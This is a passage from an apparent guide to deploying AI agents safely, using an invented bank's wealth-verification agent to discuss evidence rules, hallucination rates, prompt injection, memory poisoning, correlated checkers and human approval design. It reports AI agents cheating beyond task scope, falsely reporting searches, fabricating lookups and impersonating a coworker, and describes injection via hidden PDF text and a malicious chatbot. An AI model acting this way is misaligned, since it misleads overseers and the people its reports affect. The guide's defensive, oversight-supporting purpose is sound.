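Prior beliefs can be correct, as alcohol does cause throat cancer, and Yang accepts that an analyst with good prior beliefs may reach better answers. But people often delegate an analysis to learn what one body of evidence shows, and they may not know which beliefs the agent has added to it. At the bank, this could make the officer count the same concern twice. Suppose documents like the client's are four times as likely if the client's account is true as if it is false. An officer who starts from even odds because of the client's country should end at 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the account is true. If the agent has already reduced the documents' ratio to 2 to 1 because of the same country, the officer ends at 67%.

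Yang states two main limits: the datasets were synthetic and lack the full complexity of real ones, and each agent worked in one session with no user to challenge its choices. The tasks also required a definite answer, and the election task explicitly ruled out "cannot determine", so the results do not show how often these models would have declined to draw a conclusion if allowed to.

Clearer instructions narrowed GLM-5.2's gap between alcohol and vaccination but did not close it. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 72 when the prompt specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and to 54 when the materials also made clear that the visits and medication came after the exposure. Yang recommends that researchers document models' prior beliefs across subjects, that developers find ways to enforce consistent standards of evidence, and that deployers run controlled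 tests beforehand and examine how an agent reached its answer. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are somewhat encouraging, since its yes-or-no answers did not vary with the label in the medical and conflict tasks and varied only a little in the election task. It often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the interim results fitted its beliefs. Deployers can aim for the same effect by setting the rules of evidence before the agent opens a file.

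### How a clean analysis hides the deciding choice

A reader of the vaccination results would have had trouble spotting the problem. Each run ended with a statistical model, an estimate, a confidence score and a short account of the method. Adjusting for doctor's visits looks careful, and a reader would have to know when the visits took place to object. The final answer could also give only accurate numbers and still leave out that the agent had already run the correct analysis and passed over its result.

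In the same way, a memo can hide an agent's choice of how thoroughly to search. The agent might write "The registry has no record of the company" after one search with a misspelled name or after a dozen searches with every known spelling. Asking the agent to explain itself only partly helps because a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, as IMDA warns.

The specification should therefore require the memo to list any choice that would have changed the conclusion if the agent had made it differently. If two companies share a name and the agent attributed the 2016 sale to one of them, the officer needs to see both companies and the agent's reason for choosing that one. The full list of searches and rejected results belongs in the audit log, so that the officer can easily find the few important choices in the memo.

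A team can also look for hidden choices by changing the framing. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, has a benchmark that checks whether a model's decision holds when someone reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. The bank can similarly extend its swap test to the client's country while holding the search results fixed. If the list of unexplained items changes, the agent is using the country as evidence.

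### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The rule that an agent must admit when evidence is insufficient works only if the model follows it, and leading models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark and calls the result a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The October figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

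| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines these rates as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so they are not error rates. A model that answers more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the highest net score, 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 12% of all questions wrong, a guessing rate of about 57%. A model with a 4% guessing rate that answered only half the questions correctly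 would get 2% wrong and leave 48% without a full answer.

Which is better depends on what happens to the unanswered questions. The bank's officers can follow up on a gap that the memo reports, but they may never notice an invented fact, so the bank should accept more gaps to get fewer inventions. But it should not choose a model on the lowest rate alone. A model that refused every question would score zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%. The setting also matters. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, so a team should test and record the exact setting it will use.

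A model that treats evidence consistently can still guess often. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model in Yang's experiment, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it guessed 92% of the time on an earlier version of the benchmark. The benchmark also tests what a model can recall, whereas the bank's agent works from documents. For a more relevant measure, the bank can take closed files, remove the one document that proves a claim, and count how often the agent still treats the claim as proven.

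The team must also decide how the agent expresses its confidence. IMDA suggests showing a confidence score to people who approve an agent's actions. A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten of the claims given that score turn out to be true, and a bank may never learn the truth about many of its clients' claims. Labels based on the evidence are easier to check, because a score can't be verified from one file. For example, anyone can verify whether an independent source supports a claim.

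### Invented evidence in an official report

In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the Associated Press reported. The report reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

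Even so, the errors were not harmless, because the department had published a report with invented support and an outsider found the problem. The sensible recommendations may even have made checking the references seem less necessary.

Courts have the same problem on a larger scale. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for fabrications. In one case, the sanctions exceeded $110,000 after lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

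Ordinary software can catch much of this. The agent saves every source it uses, and a program checks that each quotation, registration number and amount in the memo appears in the saved copy. A match doesn't show that the source supports the claim, so a person or a second model still has to compare the two. In a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The bank can apply the same rule when it grades memos.

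### Feedback from the agent's own work

Rules that work on the first day can fail once the agent starts to change its surroundings. Benthall and Clark cover this kind of feedback in the design step where they look for perverse results. The team asks whether the system's activity will make the data around it differ from its training data, whether the system will bias its own data, and whether stakeholders will change their behaviour in response to it. The team then turns each likely problem into a test, a limit or an additional objective.

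A system that reuses past answers, as Cyber Sierra's does with old questionnaires, can repeat their errors. At the bank, a mistaken memo about one client could become a source for a memo about the client's business partner. If the first client's next review then cited the partner's memo, one mistake would look like two sources in agreement. The bank can prevent this by never accepting a memo as evidence. An officer who wants to use an earlier finding has to go back to the document behind it.

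Learning from past decisions is riskier still. If the bank adjusted the agent using the outcomes of accepted clients, it would learn about some of the criminals it had let in but almost nothing about the honest people it had refused, because refused clients have no later record at the bank that could prove the refusal wrong. The agent could then become stricter with similar clients, which would remove even more of the evidence that it was mistaken. To find these errors, someone has to reinvestigate a random sample of refused files without seeing the memo.

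Like relationship managers, clients' advisers may adapt to the agent by ordering whichever kind of valuation report leaves no open questions. Some of this is welcome, since the bank wants better documents. But a type of document becomes less useful for distinguishing well-supported claims from weak ones when every client supplies it. Compliance can watch for a sudden rise in one type of document or in near-identical wording.

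### The invented bank's entries

All figures in these entries are invented. The rules apply to each source of wealth that compliance classifies as material.

| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | Who owned the asset, when, what did they receive for it, and where did the money go? The client's account is a claim to check, not evidence. |
| Allowed sources | Documents in the client's file and the company, land, court and insolvency registers on compliance's approved list. Earlier memos are never evidence. |
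| Precedence | For ownership and dates: official register, then signed contract. For amounts received: bank statement, then contract, then tax return. The memo shows every material disagreement. |
| Independence | Documents that repeat information from the same person or company count as one source. |
| Freshness | Present facts: a register entry retrieved within the past 30 days. Past events: a document from within a year of the event. Software removes superseded versions before the agent starts. |
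| Contrary evidence | For each asset, the agent searches for another owner, insolvency before the sale and lawsuits over it. If dates or amounts conflict, it also checks for registration delays, currency differences and instalments. |
| When to stop | When every required search has produced a result or failed three times. Agreement among the client's documents does not end the search early. |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent marks a claim "not established" unless at least one source independent of the client supports it. It lists what it searched and what is missing, and does not estimate the answer. |
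| Reported confidence | One label per claim: independently supported, contradicted or not established. No percentages. If sources conflict, "contradicted" applies even if another source supports the claim. |
| Deciding choices | The memo lists each choice between sources or identities that would have changed a label. |
| Model choice | In 100 closed files with the decisive document removed, the agent must mark the claim "not established" in at least 98. |
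| Framing | The swap test also changes the client's country, with search results held fixed. |
| Feedback | Each quarter, an officer who has not seen the memo investigates 20 randomly chosen refused files. Compliance reviews any type of document whose use has doubled since the previous quarter. |

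## Tracing failures inherited from models, data, tools and other agents

Suppose a company registry goes down for ten minutes, and the invented bank's search tool returns an empty list instead of an error message. The agent finds no record of the client's company and, following its rules of evidence, marks the sale "not established". The officer may then refuse an honest client, although the agent made no mistake with the information it had.

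An inherited failure is an error or weakness that an agent gets from its model, data, tools, suppliers or other agents. For example, models tend to judge sound evidence by their prior beliefs. A deployer usually can't fix the source of the failure, but it can find out what the agent depends on and how a fault in each component would show up.

### Habits from training and changes by suppliers

Training gives a model habits as well as skills. Roig compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and attributed the newer one's better results to further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. Size was a poor guide to performance, and on some tasks a Llama model with 400 billion parameters did only marginally better than a Granite model with 32 billion. One recurring habit was acting without checking, such as guessing how a database was organised. At the bank, an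 agent with this habit might mistake a document's filing date for the date of the sale.

Some models also cheat, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines as going outside the scope of a task or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. None of the models in its evaluations was told to cheat. The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

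A new model may cheat in different ways from the old one, so a deployer that switches models should test each candidate for cheating before choosing one. The bank's agent might, for example, report three registry searches after running only one. Ordinary software can catch this by comparing the searches listed in the memo with the tool's query log.

A supplier's updates can also change a model's behaviour, and Benthall and Clark warn that quality may decline once customers are locked in. To detect changes, the bank can run the same set of reference files every week and compare the results. It should choose these files deliberately. If an update caused errors only in a type of file that makes up 2% of the total, a random set of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing no files of that type (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The bank should compare the results claim by claim, because a small set cannot reveal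 a modest change in the overall error rate.

Pinning a version means requesting one exact release of a model instead of the newest one. This prevents most unexpected changes, but the bank still needs its reference files because suppliers eventually retire old releases and may change the filters and other software around a model.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, including new models, modified tools, business changes and drops in performance. It suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, but small changes in wording can have large effects. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, telling GPT-4o that it was Gemini almost completely reversed which of the two names it favoured. A prompt change should therefore at least trigger a run of the reference files.

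### Stale data and errors that look like answers

Deployers often have to use databases that already exist. Safin and Balta point out that a search tool with out-of-date results limits an agent no matter how well the team configures everything else. The invented bank's freshness rule could let out-of-date data through. It requires a registry entry that the agent retrieved within the past 30 days, but a company that resells registry data might supply a copy it made three months ago, and the retrieval date would still be today's. To prevent this, the tool has to return the date of the data itself, and the agent has to reject any entry without one.

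An error is harder to notice when it looks like an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model supplier's content filter rejected a request and the coordinating agent crashed. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The original annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures, most often the one that browsed the web. A team that trusted their labels would have worked on the wrong component.

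Tools can also report success without doing anything useful. In some of the runs, an agent entered placeholder text where a real access key or file path belonged, and the tool accepted it.

The best remedy is for the tool to return different codes for a match, no match and a failed search. Software can then prevent the agent from treating a failed search as a valid result. The bank can also regularly send a control query for a company it knows is in the registry. If that query finds nothing, other empty results from around the same time are unreliable.

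### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in a document as a command. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. A client could use white text in a PDF to tell the agent that compliance had already verified the sale. The bank's agent can't move money or email anyone, but those limits offer little protection here, because the harm comes from false information in the memo.

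Signs of prompt injection include actions that the task doesn't call for and statements in the output that have no source. The team can test a suspicious passage by deleting it from a copy of the file and running the agent again to see whether the result changes.

Google and three Singapore government agencies tested this kind of attack on agents that operate a computer through its screen, according to an IMDA case study. One agent tested the safety of other companies' chatbots, so it had to read their replies. The testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies, and the agent sometimes went to whatever web address the chatbot gave it. A list of approved websites would have blocked those visits. The case study doesn't report how often the attack worked.

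Another company, Stability Solutions, has employees read outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. This may be practical for a demonstration agent with few visitors. At the bank, employees would have to read every document in 1,000 files, and they still would not see white text.

Taint tracing is a more systematic approach in which the team labels every input that an outsider could have written, then follows it through the workflow to see where it could do harm. IMDA recommends it for complex systems and refers readers to guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The agency released the final version in June 2026, and its measures are voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

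At the bank, the label starts on the client's documents. It stays on the names, dates and sums that the agent extracts from them, because a model's paraphrase of untrusted text is no more trustworthy than the original. Registry entries need the label too, even though the registry is official, because companies write much of its text and someone could register a business description that contains instructions for an AI agent. The memo combines all of this material, so it also carries the label.

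If the label spreads to everything, it no longer helps anyone decide what to check, so the team needs points in the workflow where it can safely remove the label. For example, a model with no tools could read the client's documents and fill in a form, and ordinary code could confirm that each date field contains only a date. The rest of the agent would see only the form. IMDA recommends similar fixed formats for messages between agents, to reduce the chance that stray instructions spread. A client could still supply a false date, but the agent's search for independent evidence may expose it. The client's explanation of how they made their money will not fit into such a form, so that text has to keep its label until it reaches the officer.

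### Memory and other agents

Stored memory can carry an error from one job to the next. An attacker may plant false information for an agent to store and use later. IMDA lists this as a common threat and calls it "memory poisoning". An honest mistake can spread the same way. At the bank, the sign of a carried-over error would be a statement in a memo that has no source in that client's file.

The simplest control is to give the agent no memory between files. If it needs memory, each stored item should have a source and an expiry date. Standard checks for corrupted data are not enough because, as Wang and colleagues note, a stored statement can be intact and still be wrong.

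When one agent hands work to another, the recipient may know only what the message contains. In about 20% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined from one system, the error began when the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task. The team could then do that task well without answering the user's request. A deployer can reduce this risk by attaching the user's original request, unchanged, to every handover and comparing the final result with that request.

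Safin and Balta warn that errors are harder to trace to a subordinate agent than to a person who made the decision directly. The output should therefore identify which agent contributed each claim.

### How errors compound

If each of the hypothetical bank's five steps succeeds 98% of the time, Benthall and Clark's compounding calculation gives the whole job a success rate of 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. About 96 of every 1,000 files would then be faulty. The bank allows material errors in 3% of memos, or 30 per 1,000, so if all the faulty files had material errors, the agent would have more than three times the limit.

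The number of faulty files falls if errors tend to occur in the same files. It would be 20 if the same badly scanned files caused all the errors at every step, and 100 if no file contained more than one error, so 96 is close to the worst case at these error rates.

A shared cause can also concentrate errors in time. If a registry fault produced 192 faulty files in one month and none in the next, the average would still be 96 a month, but a team that tested the agent only in the second month would badly underestimate the error rate.

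Corrections also reduce the number. Suppose the bank adds a check after each step. The number of faulty files then depends on how many errors the check detects and how many of those the agent repairs:

| Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Remaining error rate per step | Faulty files per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | 96 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.2% | 59 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.56% | 28 |

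Only the last combination meets the bank's limit. However, an error that the agent detects but can't repair is much less dangerous if the memo warns the officer about it. With 80% detection, about 20 files would contain an unflagged error, however good the repairs were.

Benthall and Clark recommend monitoring each step as well as the whole job, with simple tests where critical information enters and leaves the system. One such test is the bank's program that compares the memo's quotations and numbers with saved sources. It doesn't depend on a language model.

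### When the checker makes the same mistake

Many teams use a second language model to check the first. Suppose the bank runs such a checker once, on finished memos, and it misses 20% of faulty ones. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the fault, about 19 of the 96 faulty memos will get past it. But if half of the faults come from a weakness that both models share, and the checker misses all of these, then those 48 memos will get past it along with about 10 of the others, for a total of about 58.

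Adding another copy of the checker barely helps. Two checkers would let through about four faulty memos if their misses were unrelated, but about 50 with the shared weakness. No number of extra copies could reduce that total below 48.

Using a model from another developer to check an agent's work helps only if the two models have different weaknesses. In Yang's medical experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which come from different developers, both made the same mistaken adjustment in most runs when the harmful exposure was labelled as vaccination. GLM-5.2 would therefore have been a poor choice to check Claude's results. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the mistake and might have caught it. Khan and colleagues likewise found that different models' source preferences were strongly correlated. Neither experiment had one model check another's work, so neither measured how many errors a checker would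 miss.

The checker's information matters as much as its model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a checker with the same information as the original agent added little. To find a company that the memo left out, a checker needs to read the registry results as well as the memo. The bank should measure how many of the agent's real mistakes the checker catches, because mistakes that the team plants for the test may be easier to spot and may not reflect the weaknesses that the models share.

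### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

An error can enter an agent's work long before anyone notices it. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

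To find out where such errors begin, Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude identified the earliest error that contributed to the failure, then recorded how that error spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it and which controls could have caught it.

People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In these, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 37 runs, Claude placed the first error earlier than people had, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

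Across all 95 runs, 42% of the first errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never happened. In another 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation. Faulty tools, outside systems and handovers between agents accounted for about 17%. A team that inspected its tools and data but not its model's behaviour would have missed most of these errors.

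The agents often had the evidence they needed to avoid failure. In 72% of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief on which the old one was based. These figures probably understate how well agents recover, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs in which the agents recovered completely.

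Claude also judged which controls would have observed the error and reached the part of the system that it affected. More than one control could reach the same run, but only one counted as the most direct:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 |
| Written terms for the task, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
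| Checking beliefs against outside systems before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for stopping when progress stalls | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |

Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, as it would have blocked many of the fabrications. Restarting from a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have repeated the same faulty plan.

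The share of failures that each control reached is a judgment based on the records, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of the controls in place. A judge that reached 74% of failures might also raise many false alarms. They report no measure of agreement between Claude and human annotators using the same protocol, although the first error Claude identified was within one step of the human-labelled mistake in 59% of the 88 runs. The tasks were mostly answering questions and programming in closed test environments, so the results are a poor guide to defences against prompt injection. The finding about unused evidence is still useful to the bank, whose checker should start with the search results that the memo leaves out.

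### Recording dependencies and containing outside agents

A dependency inventory lists every component the agent relies on, with its version, its supplier, what it does and what happens if it fails. Teams easily overlook components they didn't choose, such as the software that turns scans into text, the reseller behind a registry tool or the model supplier's content filter. Recording which services the agent contacts during a test run can reveal some of these components.

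The team also needs a list of assumptions, each with an owner who tests it by a set date. The owner can test "The registry tool returns an error code when a search fails" by disconnecting the registry and checking for the code, but "The registry tool is reliable" is too vague to test.

Some suppliers will not provide the information a deployer needs. IMDA suggests asking suppliers how their agents handle data and whether customers can see a log of tool calls. If the answers are inadequate, the deployer can look for another product or limit what the agent may do, for example by withholding sensitive data.

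The pharmaceutical company MSD has a stricter rule for agents that come with outside vendors' software. By default, it keeps each agent within its vendor's platform, because the vendor tests the agent there but may not have thoroughly tested actions in other companies' systems. This prevents a malfunctioning agent from changing records elsewhere.

This containment makes agents less useful because they can't work across platforms. It also restricts what agents do but not where their output goes, so an error still spreads if an employee copies a faulty summary from one system into another. IMDA's case study doesn't report how many incidents the policy has prevented.

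When Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding assistants, it at first barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It began to allow approved connections only after building central logging and testing its safeguards. A deployer that adds connections one at a time can more easily tell which one caused a new problem.

### The invented bank's entries

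The bank's inventory covers the model, the text-recognition software, the registries and the reseller. All the figures are invented.

| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One pinned version. The bank runs 60 reference files, covering every document type and registry, each week and after any change to the model, prompt or tools. An officer reviews every claim whose label changes. |
| False reports of work | Software compares the searches listed in each memo with the registry tool's record of queries and blocks the memo if they differ. |
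| Scanned documents | Code checks that totals add up and that registration numbers have a valid format. Failures go to an officer. |
| Registries | The tool returns "match", "no match" or "failed", with the date of the data. It sends a control query every ten minutes. If one fails, the agent repeats every search since the last successful one. |
| Untrusted content | All client documents and all registry text. A model without tools converts the documents into a fixed form. The client's explanation appears in the memo only as a labelled quotation. |
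| Memory | None between files. |
| Outside agents | None. The bank has switched off the AI assistant in the reseller's software. |
| Checker | A model from another developer that reads the documents and all search results, then lists anything important that the memo omits. It must catch at least 80% of the agent's real errors in closed files. |
| Expected errors | About 96 faulty files per 1,000 before checks, if each step succeeds 98% of the time. Checks and repairs must reduce this to 30 or fewer. |
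| Assumption: data age | The reseller's data is no more than seven days old. The compliance data manager compares 20 entries with the official registries each month. |
| Assumption: notice | The model supplier gives 60 days' notice before it retires a version. The head of procurement confirms this at each contract renewal. |

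## Designing human oversight that catches errors

Automatic checks miss some errors, and the invented bank relies on its four officers to catch the rest. Whether they can depends on what the bank gives them. An officer needs information from outside the memo, because rereading it will not reveal a company that it leaves out. The officer also needs to know the subject and the agent's usual mistakes. IMDA warns that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the expertise to judge whether the code is robust. The officer needs enough time, and the authority to hold up a client whom a relationship manager is keen to accept. The officer also needs a workable alternative to approval, because a busy officer will tend to approve a memo if returning it means rebuilding the file by hand before the same deadline.

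An organisation can name a reviewer without providing any of this. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an oversight role that someone actually carries out with one that is "merely formally assigned".

### Choosing when people step in

A team can arrange oversight in several ways, and most deployments need more than one:

| Arrangement | Where it works best | Main weakness |
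|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A few important actions | Frequent requests turn approval into a habit |
| Approve at checkpoints | The team knows beforehand which steps matter | An early error can reach the reviewer inside polished, finished work |
| Review a sample afterwards | Many cases, with errors that are mild or easy to undo | Errors outside the sample remain |
| Watch and interrupt | Slow work with visible signs of trouble | Attention drifts, and the agent may act faster than the person |
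| Set terms in advance | Long or fast runs with many small actions | The terms may not fit a situation that nobody foresaw |

Baum and colleagues call the last arrangement anticipatory oversight. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, lets the agent work within them, inspects the results and revises the rules. She would lose most of the agent's benefit if she approved every reply, and if she only reviewed patterns afterwards, she could learn too late that it had mishandled something confidential.

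The invented bank has already done much of this by specifying the agent's permitted actions, stop conditions and rules of evidence. Some of these rules state when a person must step in. They cannot replace that later intervention, and Baum and colleagues do not propose that they should. Their paper is a philosophical argument and reports no trial. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

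### What triggers a checkpoint

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
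- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A team can attach most of these triggers to particular tools. Unusual behaviour is harder to turn into a trigger because someone has to define what is usual. At the bank, software could alert an officer when the agent makes three times the median number of registry queries for a file. That would catch an agent that kept repeating searches, but not one that stopped after a single search, so the bank needs a lower limit too.

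IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no reviewer is reachable, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. Otherwise, an agent could act without approval whenever its reviewers were away. The default blocks the agent's action without refusing the person it affects. If no officer is available, the bank's agent may not order a paid registry report, and the client's file waits until one is. When waiting would be dangerous, the agent may need standing permission to act, such as permission to shut down a pump it monitors. The team has to specify that exception before deployment.

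### Requests that people can judge

IMDA advises sending reviewers short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. The type of response the reviewer gives should suit the action. A yes or no is enough for database access, but editing a plan may be more useful than just accepting or refusing it. For high-risk actions, the reviewer can be required to write a justification before approving or rejecting.

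Frequent or unclear approval requests contribute to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show users what they were approving. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

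Tencent's coding system CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language, according to IMDA's case study. An agent that misunderstands a command may explain it wrongly, so software should work out the effects where it can, such as which files a command would delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

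Rejecting an AI system's output should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If the bank's officers can approve a memo with one click but have to fill in a form to return it, they will correct fewer mistakes.

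### Tying approval to the exact action

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. Cuneo and colleagues apply this rule in their fictional bank, where each approval covers one specific payment and expires. Clients approve payments in the bank's own interface, which shows the official details rather than the agent's description. The service that sends the money then checks the payment against the approval and the current rules. The agent has no credentials to bypass this service.

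Suppose a client approves a $400 electricity bill, but malicious text in the bill makes the agent substitute another payee. A general permission to "pay the bill" would let the payment through. If the approval names the payee, the service detects the mismatch and rejects the payment. Cuneo and colleagues also plan for the connection failing just after a payment goes through. The system must check whether the bill was paid before it tries again, or it could pay twice on one approval. If the approval control stops working, no new payments go out.

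A permission request should give the reviewer separate options to refuse the proposed method and to refuse the goal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several permission requests, but the agent kept pursuing another approach. Refusing one command is too narrow if the reviewer objects to the purpose of the action. Refusing the goal should stop the work until a person restarts it.

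At the invented bank, an officer's approval should likewise cover one version of a memo and the evidence behind it. If the agent later adds a registry result, the officer has to approve the memo again, with the changes marked.

### How often people approve without checking

The best measurements come from software development, where agents constantly ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

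Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files, though that would not explain why the testers caught fewer commands as sessions went on. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

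Users reject 39% of the plans that agents present, a higher rate than for small requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people engage more when a request gives them something substantial to judge. Asking users to review whole pieces of work at a few checkpoints may therefore catch more errors than asking them to approve many small requests.

People who carefully review an agent's code often still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of a security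 or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the survey does show why training reviewers about risk is a weak remedy by itself. Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

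### The shortcuts reviewers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it jointly with the agent, and reviewed the result. Most of their effort went into planning and review. They rarely watched the agent in real time, and those who did mostly skimmed. One developer tried to redirect an agent that had gone wrong, but it did not recover, so the developer had to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

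Reviewing was difficult because the developers had not written the code and there was a lot of it. Each time the agent fixed something, they also had to check everything again in case it had changed other parts. They relied on four shortcuts:

- judging the agent's plan and assuming that it had followed it;
- treating code that passed its tests as correct;
- skimming the output and the agent's reasons for signs of trouble;
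- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well.

The last shortcut removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer also became more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right if both models are prone to the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, the interviews took place in mid-2025, and the tasks were fairly small, so people may supervise today's longer-running agents differently. The bank can still expect its officers to develop similar shortcuts, such as assuming that a memo is sound because the sums add up. It should ask them which shortcuts they use and test whether those shortcuts miss errors.

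### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experience reduces it but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product's error rate may differ from 12 in 40.

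*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI advice, or about 7%, the experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. In another 29, they corrected a wrong judgement. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates the influence of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The experts had made their own estimates before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. The bank can copy this by having officers list the client's main sources of wealth from the documents before they open the memo.

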